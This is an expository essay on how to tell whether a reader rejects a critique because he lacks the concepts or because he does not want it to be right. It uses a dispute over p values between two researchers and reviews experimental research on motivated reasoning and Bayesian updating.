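# Telling motivated resistance from conceptual distance when a critique seems unclear

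## What can make a critique seem unclear

When a reader finds a critique unclear, the cause may be the writing, what the reader knows, or what the reader wants. Conceptual distance means that the reader lacks the concepts, background steps and standards of evidence needed to follow the critique. Motivated resistance means that the reader fails to follow or accept the critique because he does not want it to be right, usually without noticing. An observer may find the two hard to tell apart, since in both cases the reader says, perhaps sincerely, that the point makes no sense. The problem comes up in peer review, quarrels between scientific schools and online technical communities, wherever someone has to decide whether to explain a point again or give up.

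Suppose Ben, an experimental psychologist, tests whether a study technique improves recall. The group that used the technique does better, and Ben reports a p value of 0.04, just under the customary 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Ana, a colleague with more training in statistics, reads his draft and tells him that his p value depends on data he never observed. Ben replies that he cannot see what the objection is.

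### What Ana is objecting to

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. In Ben's case, the model assumes that the technique does nothing (the "null hypothesis"), and the summary is the difference between the two groups' average scores. So 0.04 means that if the technique did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least as large as Ben's in 4 experiments out of 100. It does not mean there is a 4 percent chance that the technique is useless. Researchers confuse the two often enough that the American Statistical Association devoted one of the statement's six principles to the difference.

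Ana's objection is about the words "or larger". Suppose chance alone would give exactly Ben's difference 3 percent of the time and a larger one 1 percent of the time. The p value is the sum, 0.04, and a quarter of it comes from larger differences that did not happen. If the chance of a larger difference had been 3 percent instead, the p value would have been 0.06 and Ben's result would have missed the customary 0.05 cutoff, even with the same scores. Such changes do occur. For example, the same run of coin tosses gives different p values depending on the experimenter's rule for when to stop.

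Behind the complaint stands another way of weighing evidence, the Bayesian one, and its vocabulary is useful for describing Ben as well as his statistics. The prior is how probable a hypothesis is before one looks at the new evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is once one has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' theorem connects them, here in the notation of The Change Lab's *The Basics of the Bayesian Approach* (2024):

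P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, so P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, scales the result so that the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to one. The term "likelihood" can confuse newcomers because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary English but not in statistics, where several incompatible hypotheses can all have a high likelihood on the same data.

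That line doesn't include differences larger than Ben's. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general rule, which statisticians call the likelihood principle, that once the data are in, the likelihood contains all the information relevant to the inference. Tests that yield p values break this rule, which is a serious defect to someone who accepts the rule.

Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, agree that significance tests take account of results that did not occur, but deny that this is a criticism. A tester wants to know how often a procedure would mislead, which depends on what else the procedure might have produced. Their example is a researcher who makes twenty independent comparisons where no true difference exists. The chance that at least one of them comes out "significant" at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the researcher reports only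 that one, it looks impressive, and a reader can see the problem only by considering the other results that could have come up. Specialists have not settled the matter. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, collected 21 criteria that different schools apply to measures of evidence and observed that no single measure has satisfied everyone.

### Five explanations of Ben's reply

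Ben's "I cannot see what the objection is" has at least five possible explanations.

- Ana has put the point badly, or there is no point. Her sentence could easily sound like a charge that Ben invented data or filled in missing scores. It could also be a slogan she picked up and cannot develop, in which case Ben sees no objection because she has not made one.
- Ben lacks a concept or a step. Perhaps his software prints the p value and he never learned that the calculation includes outcomes beyond his own. Or he knows that much but has never met the likelihood principle, and so cannot get from "it counts results that did not occur" to "it is a poor measure of evidence". This is conceptual distance.
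- Ben understands the critique and has different evidence or different priors. He means that he sees no force in it. If he discounts it because it conflicts with what he already believes, whatever he wishes, this is prior-driven resistance.
- The critique contradicts Ben's beliefs, and he takes it in less well for that reason. Psychologists have found that readers often build a weaker mental representation of texts that contradict what they believe, which they call the text-belief consistency effect. Here Ben's beliefs interfere with his grasp of the argument, before he gets as far as judging it.
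- Ben does not want it to be right. His paper rests on that 0.04, and so do several earlier ones. This is motivated resistance, a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion; showing experimentally that wishes have this effect, apart from prior beliefs, is harder than it sounds.

People easily mistake prior-driven resistance for stubbornness. Suppose Ana, a careful colleague, objects to Ben's use of p values, and that careful colleagues raise such objections four times as often against unfit methods as against sound ones. A newcomer who starts out 50 percent confident that p values are unfit for Ben's purpose should move to 80 percent. Ben has used p values for fifteen years and has seen many of his results replicate, so he starts at 5 percent and should move to about 17 percent. Both updates are correct responses to the same evidence,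 and Ben still thinks Ana is probably wrong. The numbers are invented, and the example doesn't show that Ben's 5 percent prior was reasonable. It does show that someone can understand a critique, give it due weight, and still reject it.

These five causes can occur together. For example, Ana's sentence is short and cryptic, Ben never learned where p values come from, and he has a paper to protect. One cause can also make another worse. If Ben dreads the answer, he may not look up what "more extreme" means, and then a gap he could close with ten minutes' reading stays open for years. In that case he both lacks a concept and doesn't want the critique to be right, and arguing over which is the "real" explanation would miss how the two interact.

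Ben may be no better placed than Ana to sort this out, because a missing step and an unwelcome conclusion can both make a critique feel as if it doesn't add up to an objection. In *The Fog of Debate* (2022), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a colleague, William Lycan, who had believed all his adult life in physicalism, the view that mental properties are or reduce to physical ones. In the 1980s Lycan wrote a book that dismissed the rival view, dualism, with the stock arguments. In 2006 he taught a graduate seminar in the role of a committed dualist. On closer inspection, he found that arguments he had thought compelling were unpersuasive, and he came to compare his own physicalism to a faith. As a professional philosopher he clearly had the concepts, yet he had spent some two decades with those arguments without noticing their weaknesses. This is one man's report, and it leaves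 open whether belief or wish had hidden the weaknesses from him.

### Ballantyne's four conditions

Ana has even less to go on, only one sentence from Ben. Ballantyne's essay is about people in her position, who want to change someone's mind by argument but lack good information about that person. He names four "clarity conditions" and says that a debater is in a fog when all or a significant part of them fail. The fog comes in degrees, and a debater can be in it without knowing.

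Standpoint holds when the person arguing correctly understands, before presenting the argument, what the audience already thinks about the issue. Ana may think Ben mistakes his p value for the probability that the technique is useless, and may aim her remark at that mistake. If Ben never made it, her remark doesn't address his actual view. Such errors are common among people who know their opponents well. Ballantyne cites a survey of English professors in California, divided into traditionalists and revisionists over the literary canon. Both camps exaggerated their differences and underestimated how far they agreed on which books to put on an introductory syllabus. People also tend to listen less after hearing a cruder view attributed to them than the one they hold.

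Ben may not understand Ana's critique because he is distracted, doesn't know a technical term, or is listening only for something to rebut. Her remark also leaves out parts of the argument, which Ben can fill in only if he already knows them. Ana will have trouble noticing this because of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of thinking about a subject as someone who knows less would. The words "data he never observed" remind her of the whole calculation, which Ben may not know.

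Force is the condition that the audience is justified in accepting the conclusion after understanding the argument. It can fail even when Comprehension holds, because what a person is justified in believing depends on all of their evidence. If Ben has read Mayo and Hand, he can restate Ana's point, grant the arithmetic and still reject the premise that unobserved outcomes are irrelevant. Some arguments leave no room for this. Ballantyne calls them knockdown arguments and doubts that they exist for every position on contentious questions. They seem scarce in the dispute over p values. Wasserstein and Lazar recall that when the American Statistical Association brought 20 specialists together for two days in 2015 to draft its statement, the group found points of agreement fairly easily and points of intense disagreement just as easily. Ana may still feel sure that Ben ought to be convinced,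 because people tend to judge what someone else should believe by asking what they would believe in that person's place, without setting aside their own evidence.

Feedback requires that we accurately interpret the audience's behavioural reactions to our argument. This condition is the one most clearly in doubt here, because Ballantyne describes three ways it fails and Ben's reply could be an example of any of them. First, his reply may be false. He may understand Ana perfectly well but have no answer and prefer to look puzzled than to admit defeat, or he may have an answer but want to get back to work without a quarrel. Second, his reply may be poor. He may sense that something is wrong with her argument but be unable to say what, so that "I don't see it" is the best he can do. Third, his reply may be accurate and clear enough, but Ana may mistake his puzzlement for an attempt to save face.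 Even a more definite objection might mislead her, because people do not always state the doubt that holds them back. One sign of this is that the doubt remains after Ana answers the objection.

"I don't understand" is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Ben might say it because he cannot parse the sentence, because he can parse it but cannot see why it matters, or because he sees exactly why it is supposed to matter and disagrees. In conversation, his tone of voice might help Ana tell which, but in a comment thread she has only the text. Ballantyne points to experiments in which people who heard someone explain a belief judged the speaker more mentally capable than did people who read the same words. So a written "I don't see the objection" may make Ben look slower or less thoughtful than he is.

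None of the four conditions concerns what the audience wants. Motivated resistance can enter at Comprehension, if Ben's reluctance keeps him from following the argument. It can also enter after Force, if Ben understands the argument and should agree given his evidence, but doesn't. Force can still hold in that case because it concerns what he would be justified in accepting. Ana cannot tell from Ben's reply whether he is resisting in this way or his evidence permits him to disagree, unless she knows what that evidence is.

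### Why the diagnosis matters

Each explanation calls for a different next step. If Ana wrote badly, she should rewrite, and if she cannot, she should consider dropping the point. If Ben lacks a step, she should supply it, starting with what the software adds up, and expect this to take more than one remark. If he has other evidence, further explanation will not help, and she needs to ask what he knows that she does not, or bring something new. If his beliefs are interfering with his reading, she might first make the point about a method on which he has no settled view. If he does not want her to be right, it may be most useful to make agreeing easier for him, for instance by discussing a stranger's paper before his own or by talking in private.

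Choosing the wrong explanation does harm as well as wasting effort. If Ben has followed the whole debate and disagrees, a tutorial in elementary statistics will insult him. If he merely lacks a concept, a hint that he is protecting his paper gives him a good reason to end the conversation before he learns it. The five explanations also have different consequences for Ana. Bad writing means more work for her, and different evidence means she might be mistaken. If Ben has a motive to resist, she has nothing to fix or reconsider, which gives her some reason to be slow to settle on that explanation.

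## Motivated reasoning and how experiments separate it from prior belief

Ana may suspect that Ben does not want her to be right, but she can observe only what he says and does. Psychologists have the same difficulty with the people in their experiments, and have spent decades looking for situations in which someone who wants a conclusion to be true would behave differently from someone who merely believes it.

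Much of this work goes back to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to be correct, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats these as separate quantities, so Ben can care a great deal about whether his study technique works and also badly want the answer to be yes. Some psychologists say that all reasoning is motivated, since wanting to be right is a motive too. Most keep the term for cases in which the directional goal is stronger and shifts the conclusion.

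Kunda thought that almost any wish could do this, including a wish for money or for less work. Others suspect that self-image is what matters. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist the news because he enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who he thinks he is. On the second view, Ben would defend his p value of 0.04 more because he sees himself as a competent experimenter than because he wants one publication. Psychologists have not settled the question. They have found similar biases in simple reward-learning tasks that do not involve self-image, but they do not know whether the same mechanism produces them.

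### Where a wish can enter

A wish might affect what Ben remembers, what he chooses to read, or how he judges what he has read. Hutmacher and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each effect and found it uneven.

A 1999 meta-analysis found that people recall welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. One likely reason is that people defending a position need to remember the facts against it so they can answer them. The evidence on reading is similarly mixed. On average, people prefer material that agrees with them, and researchers have seen the same preference in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. Yet highly prejudiced people pay close attention to information that contradicts their stereotypes, apparently to explain it away. Motivated reasoning could therefore lead Ben either to ignore the articles Ana sends him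 or to read them closely, so she can't learn much from either response.

Judgement of evidence is the best studied of the three, and psychologists have two accounts of how wishes affect it. On one account, a wish changes how much scrutiny people apply. Ben skims a paper that supports him and accepts it, but checks every step of Ana's argument until he finds a weak one. On the other account, a wish changes the standard they apply. People judge a politician they dislike by how politicians ought to behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. Ben could do the same by judging p values against the other methods in common use, and Ana's alternative against an ideal of what statistics should be. Both accounts could be true. But if Ben is only looking harder, the weak step he finds may be real, even if he would never have looked for it in a paper he liked.

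People also can't believe whatever they wish, because they want to seem objective, to themselves as well as to others, and so need a justification that would pass as reasonable. Such a justification is easy to find when the evidence is ambiguous. Ben could easily find one in a dispute about whether unobserved outcomes matter, but he would have almost no way to justify denying a mistake in his addition. As contrary evidence accumulates, holding out may become too implausible. Practical consequences also constrain people's beliefs. For example, a mediocre athlete who believes he is a champion learns otherwise when he races. Experimenters have reduced the bias somewhat by paying people for accurate answers or by telling them about their bias.

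It is less clear whether expertise helps. Some researchers have argued that skilled people are more prone to motivated reasoning because they are better at building excuses. McKenna and Dunning (2024) tested a version of this idea by asking 2,799 participants to interpret numerical data from studies of gun control. People reached accurate conclusions more often when the data suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning favored an explanation other than the selective use of statistical skill. *Bayesian or biased?*, which compared people's political beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold, also gives the excuse-building theory little support, because participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking generally ended up closer to the unbiased answer. Ben's training is therefore no particular reason to suspect him of motivated reasoning.

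### How a reader with no wish can look defensive

The larger difficulty is that people usually already believe what they want to be true. Ben wants p values to be sound, and after fifteen years of using them he also thinks they are. If he dismisses Ana's critique, either his wish or his prior belief could explain it. Psychologists call this observational equivalence, which means that two explanations predict the same behaviour.

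Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, gives an everyday example. A friend has attributed a saying to Mark Twain for years. You show him archival research indicating that Twain never said it, and he replies that the research doesn't look very rigorous. He may not want to accept that he has spread a mistake for so long. Or he may have heard the attribution from someone he has good reason to trust, and doubt that archives can prove a negative.

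A small calculation shows how much prior belief alone can affect a reader's response to a critique. Suppose a reader gives claim C a probability of 0.9 and thinks a critic has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, whether or not C is true. A reliable critic objects to C if and only if it is false, while an unreliable critic objects half the time, whether or not C is true. The critic then objects. For each combination of C's truth and the critic's reliability, the table gives the probability before the objection, the chance of an objection, and the product of the two.

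| Possibility | Before | Chance of an objection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C true, critic reliable | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C true, critic unreliable | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| C false, critic reliable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C false, critic unreliable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.30, the overall probability of an objection. We apply Bayes' theorem by dividing each product by that total. The probability that the critic is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. The probability of C falls from 0.9 to 0.225 / 0.30, or 0.75.

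A second reader differs only in giving C a starting probability of 0.5. His four products are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 0.5. After the objection, he still gives the critic a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and his probability for C drops to 0.25.

The believer and the neutral reader gave the objection the same weight, and neither let his wishes affect the calculation. Each divided his odds on C by three, the believer going from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1 and the neutral reader from even odds to 1 to 3. The believer seems defensive to an onlooker because he still thinks C is probably true and has decided that the critic is probably no good, while the neutral reader now thinks C is probably false and thinks no worse of the critic. If two more critics of the same kind objected independently, the believer's odds would fall to even and then to 1 to 3, which the neutral reader reached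 after one objection.

### The Fully Bayesian Equivalent

Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proved that under certain assumptions, a reader's beliefs over such a sequence never reveal that he is motivated. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, every person influenced by directional motives has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no such motives and a different prior, who holds identical beliefs after any evidence.

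Extending the example above shows why. Suppose a third reader's evidence supports a probability of only 0.5 for C, but he wants C to be true and so counts every possibility in which it is true nine times. Before the objection, he weighs 9 × 0.5 against 0.5 and reports a probability of 0.9. After it, his evidence supports 0.25 for "C true, critic unreliable", 0.5 for "C false, critic reliable" and 0.25 for "C false, critic unreliable". Counting the first of these nine times gives 2.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 3. So he reports 2.25 / 3, or 0.75, for C, and 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, for the critic's reliability. Both numbers match the believer's, and the two readers' numbers would still match after any number of further objections.

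In Little's model in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, people are torn between conclusions they wish to reach and conclusions that are plausible. The proof of equivalence holds when the wish acts as a fixed weight on the possibilities and the person otherwise handles the evidence correctly. The equivalence can fail if the wish changes along the way, or if it makes the person skip a paragraph, forget it, or misjudge how strongly it counts.

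Where the result's assumptions hold, researchers cannot detect motives by giving two groups the same information and comparing how they respond, which is a very common study design. Following people over time or asking about several beliefs at once does not help. Showing that a rational person with suitable priors could have responded as Ben did is also no evidence that Ben lacks a motive, because, by the equivalence, such a person can always be described.

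To detect motivated reasoning, researchers therefore need more than a record of how people respond to ordinary evidence. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports wide agreement that experimenters have to manipulate what people want to be true, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Other researchers have tried to construct evidence to which every unmotivated person should respond in the same way.

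### Messages that say nothing about their source

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to give people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. A participant first answers a factual question with the median of his beliefs, the number he thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The computer then randomly picks one of two sources, True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which never does. The participant sees a message from that source saying that the real answer is greater or less than his guess, and estimates how likely it is that the message came from True News.

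By his own account the answer is as likely to lie above his guess as below it. So he should expect True News to send "greater" half the time, and Fake News to send it half the time as well. Whichever message arrives, it gives him no reason to change his mind about the source. But a Republican might like to hear that murder rose under Obama, and a Democrat might like to hear the opposite. Thaler's model adds that liking to Bayes' theorem as an extra factor:

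P(T | x) ∝ P(T) × P(x | T) × M(T, x)^φ

T is the possibility that the source is True News, x is the message, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". M measures how much the person wants T to hold, given what the message says, and φ is his susceptibility to such wishes. If φ is zero, the extra factor equals one and Bayes' theorem is left. In logarithms of odds, with F for Fake News and m for the logarithm of M, the formula becomes a sum:

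log odds of T after x = log odds of T before x + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ × [m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

The design makes both probabilities in the middle term one half, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which leaves only the starting opinion and the wish. People who underreact to evidence, or who hold on to their starting opinion too strongly, should also give the same answer to "greater" as to "less".

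Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 Americans who had passed attention and comprehension checks. On nine political topics, people put the chance that a message came from True News 9.1 percentage points higher when it favoured their party than when it favoured the other. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics individually and was wider among stronger partisans. Ratings of neutral messages, such as those about the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. People also trusted messages more when they flattered their own performance on the quiz. A year later Thaler repeated the experiment with a new sample and a preregistered plan and got the same main result. Earlier studies had been inconclusive. Thaler counts three in which people responded more to good news than to bad and five in which they did not. He suggests that people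 underreact to ordinary evidence so strongly that this hides the effect of what they want to believe.

Thaler checked whether the gap arose because participants misunderstood what a median is or used their ratings to make a political statement. The gap was about the same among people whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, for whom confusing the median with the mean should make little difference. People who later had a chance to revise their guess also moved it more often in their party's direction. Someone who was only making a statement would have had no reason to do this, because their first guess would already have made it. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the message prompted people to think again about the question, and that their second thoughts were more partisan than the guess they had just given.

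The experiment also avoids Little's equivalence. If a wish only gave certain answers extra weight from the start, the median a person reports would already reflect it, and he would trust the two messages equally. The difference in trust therefore suggests that the wish affects his reasoning again when the message arrives.

The effect is modest. Participants' average trust in the political messages was about 57 percent, so a 9-point gap is roughly equivalent to treating a welcome message as 1.2 times as likely to come from the honest source, and an unwelcome one as 1.2 times as likely to come from the dishonest source. A wish of this strength would lower the confidence of the newcomer in the earlier example that p values are unfit for Ben's purpose from 80 percent to about 77. Ben probably has more at stake in his paper than a survey participant has in a murder rate, so his wish could be stronger,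 but the experiment doesn't measure how much stronger.

Thaler's experiment also gives little evidence about how people follow an argument, because the messages were one sentence long and anybody could understand them. Unlike those messages, Ana's critique contains information. Ben also knows who she is, and whether a p value is good evidence isn't a number about which he has a median belief. Thaler's participants did something similar to only one part of reading a critique, deciding whether the critic can be trusted.

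### Rating a method before seeing the result

The psychologists Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto ran experiments that were closer to what scientists do. The experiments appear in Celniker's dissertation and in *Of preferences and priors* (2024), and had 4,010 participants. Each participant read about a study on a politically charged question and rated the quality of its methods. One study, adapted from a well-known 1979 experiment, asked whether capital punishment lowers murder rates, and another asked whether trigger warnings reduce anxiety. Some participants rated the methods before learning the result and others afterwards. People who don't know the result can't be influenced by it, so these "blinded" ratings show what people think of the methods themselves and provide a baseline for the other ratings. Scientific journals use the same idea when they agree to publish a study based on its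 plan, before anyone has collected the data.

Participants had also stated separately what they wanted and what they expected. In the policy experiments, they said how much they supported the policy and how effective they thought it was. Someone may oppose the death penalty on principle but believe that it deters murder, and researchers can use such cases to estimate the influence of wishes and beliefs separately.

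Among people who knew the result, preferences and prior beliefs each affected the ratings, even when Celniker and Ditto took the other into account. The bias came mostly from people marking down results they disliked, and much less from marking up results they liked. Hiding the result during the rating also changed how credible people later found an unwelcome study and how they revised their beliefs in response.

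Jonathan Baron and John Jost had already objected to calling this kind of pattern bias. They argued that someone confident that a policy works can reasonably think less of a study that found otherwise, because something probably went wrong in the study. The believer in the table thinks less of his critic for the same reason. Celniker replies that whether a sample is large enough doesn't depend on the result, and that people who judge evidence by its conclusion can never find out that they are wrong. This reply is convincing for features a reader can see, such as sample size. It is weaker for an overall judgment of quality, because a surprising result can be a sign of a fault that the description of the methods leaves out, such as a coding error.

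Experiments also separate wishes from beliefs less completely than they seem to. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works, and measuring the two separately doesn't remove that influence. Rating scales also measure beliefs imprecisely. If two people both tick "fairly effective" but the more convinced one also supports the policy more strongly, some of the effect of his belief will show up as an effect of his preference.

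Something similar happens whenever a reader knows from the first line what a critique will conclude. Ben knows Ana will conclude that his p value is poor evidence, and Celniker and Ditto's results suggest that he will grade the steps of her argument more harshly because of it. But those results come from comparing groups, and once Ben has seen the conclusion, nobody can know how he would have graded the same steps without it. Even if his grade were harsher, the cause could be either a wish that her conclusion were false or a prior belief that it is.

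### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on a different property of rational learning. The order in which a Bayesian learns two facts doesn't affect his final belief. In log odds, he adds a term to his prior for each fact, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This is true even when one fact changes the meaning of the other, as long as he knows both by the end. But if one fact creates a wish that makes him pay less attention to what he doesn't want to hear, his final belief depends on whether he already had that wish when he learned the other fact.

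In the first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting for several offices in Colorado. Every proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully tell one participant that Democratic politicians supported it and Republican politicians opposed it, and tell another the reverse. Each participant also read a reason for or against the proposition. Some saw the politicians' positions first, and others saw the reason first.

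The usual signs of partisan bias appeared. An endorsement from a participant's own party rather than the other party raised support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour rather than one against. People rated a reason about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it agreed with their existing views. If party loyalty had biased how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have had a larger effect when it came before them. But the estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of even one point. Participants also didn't remember reasons they agreed with any better than other reasons. They seem to have treated the endorsement as information about whether a proposal was good, which it may well be for someone who generally trusts their party.

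The second study, again with 1,500 people, left parties out. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against a proposition, and participants could win a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than someone else's. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing, but some learned their side before reading and others only after. Among those who learned it after reading, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against. Among those who learned it before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points.

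Random assignment separates motivation from prior belief, because people assigned to argue for the proposition had no better reason to believe it than people assigned to argue against it. Little and Nunnari also asked for opinions after each piece of information, and the two sides' opinions were already diverging as they read. They estimate that this divergence accounts for about half of the order effect. People also used helpful information more in their arguments if they knew when they read it that it would help. These analyses were exploratory, and the planned memory test showed no clear effect.

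Order can matter for reasons unrelated to wishes. In a 1972 experiment, people remembered vague sentences about arranging things into groups much better if they learned beforehand that the sentences were about doing laundry. Knowing your side in a debate could similarly make it easier to see what a piece of information is for. People who learned their side early also had two occasions to move towards it, once on hearing it and again on writing. The design also cannot detect the kind of wish in Little's theorem, a fixed weight on the possibilities, because such a wish gives the same result in any order. Little and Nunnari regard that kind as less worrying in the long run, since people who have it will still converge as evidence accumulates.

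Of the three designs, the second study's is the closest to Ben's situation. An author who reads a critique in order to reply to it already knows which side he is on, and the experiment suggests that he will take in less of what counts against his side than if he had read the critique before he had a side to defend. But Ben chose his side, partly on evidence, and has defended it for years rather than minutes. The first study's null result is also limited, because Little and Nunnari had to pick propositions without an established party line, and they acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to abortion or immigration.

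### Whether apparent bias is mostly rational updating

Some researchers think that most apparent motivated reasoning is people sensibly using what they already believe. Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris argued in 2014 that a judgement is biased only in relation to some standard of correct judgement, which many studies of bias do not supply. Hutmacher and colleagues agree that this weakness is common. If participants rate the strength of an argument from one to seven, for example, nobody can say which number an unbiased person should have picked. Critics have also suggested that one well-known finding, that people revise their beliefs more for good news than for bad, may be a statistical artefact of how the experiments work, although its defenders dispute this.

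Druckman and McGrath (2019) make a similar case about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. Many observers attribute the division between Democrats and Republicans on the issue to people rejecting information they do not like. Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits equally well with people trying to be accurate but differing in whom they find credible. Motives may still matter, but the studies cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because changing the messenger may help if people distrust the current one, but may not help if they dislike the conclusion.

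Little and Nunnari's first study is the best evidence that apparent bias can come from inference from prior beliefs. Every familiar sign of bias appeared in it, but the one test that could separate bias from inference found no evidence of bias. Thaler's experiment and the study of randomly assigned debaters support motivated reasoning, because Thaler's messages contained no information and the debaters had no prior reason to favour their side. At least in those settings, wishes influence what people believe, by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points. No experiment has shown what share of ordinary disagreement they account for.

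A prior belief justifies discounting an objection only up to a point. In the worked example, the believer was right to lower his opinion of the critic from 0.5 to 0.17 and his confidence in C from 0.9 to 0.75. Suppose he now returns to the same objection, reminds himself that this critic is probably unreliable, and recalculates how far it should move him from 0.9. He will arrive at about 0.87, and the objection will have lost most of its force. This violates Bayes' theorem because he has used his confidence in C twice, first to discredit the critic and then to discount the objection. The mistake is easy to make and looks just like stubbornness, but a person with no stake in C could make it too.

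Some of the disagreement is about how rational people ought to reason, which no experiment can settle. On the Bayesian view, Ben should be more critical of arguments against what he has good reason to believe. On a rival view that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, he should judge an argument's quality by the same standard whatever its conclusion. They add that the Bayesian defence is only as good as the prior. Ben's confidence in p values rests on fifteen years of results, during which he chose which journals to read, which colleagues to trust and which failed studies to attribute to bad luck. If what he wanted to believe influenced those choices, it could still be the reason for his answer to Ana, even if he now responds exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

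## How people judge and understand arguments against their beliefs

Ben's reply to Ana could mean that he understands her argument and thinks it is weak, or that he hasn't understood it. Psychologists have studied both reactions to belief-inconsistent arguments (arguments for a conclusion the reader rejects). They measure how strong people think an argument is by asking them to rate it, and how well people understand it by testing what they can remember and infer after reading. People often give these arguments low ratings even though they remember them about as well as any others.

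### Rating an argument by its conclusion

The best-known study of such ratings is the 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They chose people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who believed that it does not, and gave everyone short descriptions of two studies, one supporting each view. One description might report that a state's murder rate fell after it introduced the death penalty. Participants then read criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. Each group found the study supporting its own view more convincing. Both groups also ended with more extreme opinions than before, which is the result people usually remember. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, point out that the second result follows from the first, because people who give full weight to evidence for their view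 and discount evidence against it will hold that view more strongly after reading both.

Edwards and Smith wanted to know how the discounting happens. The 1979 experiment was not ideal for this, because it covered one topic and supplied participants with criticisms they might never have thought of. So Edwards and Smith wrote arguments with a single premise and no criticisms. One was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people may be sentenced to death, and its counterpart was that the death penalty should be kept because an executed person will never commit another crime. Students at the University of Michigan first gave their opinions on 45 issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated arguments for and against seven of the positions. Edwards and Smith told them to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

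On five of the seven issues, the students took longer to read arguments they disagreed with and rated them about half as strong as arguments they agreed with. The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which the students said they knew least about. They then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. When they rejected the conclusion, most of what they wrote attacked it. They also tended to write more, although the difference was statistically clear on only three issues.

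Edwards and Smith explain the pattern as a search for counterarguments. When people read an argument, related beliefs come to mind automatically. If the argument fits those beliefs, they largely take it at face value. If it conflicts with them, they search their memory for reasons against it, which takes time, and whatever they find lowers their rating of the argument. The students recalled more when they disagreed with an argument, which counts against the simpler explanation that people on each side just know more reasons for their own side. If that were the explanation, they should recall about as much whichever argument they read.

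### What longer scrutiny suggests

The students engaged with opposing arguments rather than skimming them or giving them a low score at once. If Ben is like them, he will read Ana's critique more carefully than he would read praise, and he will come back with objections, some of which may be good. The bias lies mainly in what he leaves unexamined, since he would have missed the flaws in an equally weak argument for p values.

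This evidence is limited because the students had agreed, for five dollars, to rate every argument, whereas Ben can stop reading whenever he likes. People have also probably seen arguments for their own side more often, and familiar sentences are quicker to read. Edwards and Smith reply that students who read for longer also listed more thoughts. That would fit with students searching for counterarguments, but an unfamiliar argument might also take longer to read and give people more to write about.

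In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith studied emotional conviction, or how strongly people feel about an issue. They recruited 85 Brown University students who had clear opinions on the death penalty and middling scores on a test of facts about it. All of them read the argument about innocent people. Those who disagreed with it listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated the argument lower and raised more objections than students with weak feelings, even though their opinions were no more extreme.

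The students with strong feelings also repeated themselves more. People in the first experiment had repeated themselves too, despite instructions to list different thoughts. One student, arguing that gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt, wrote that they can provide as much care as heterosexual couples and then that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support. A long list of objections from Ben may therefore contain only one or two distinct points, so Ana should count those rather than the sentences.

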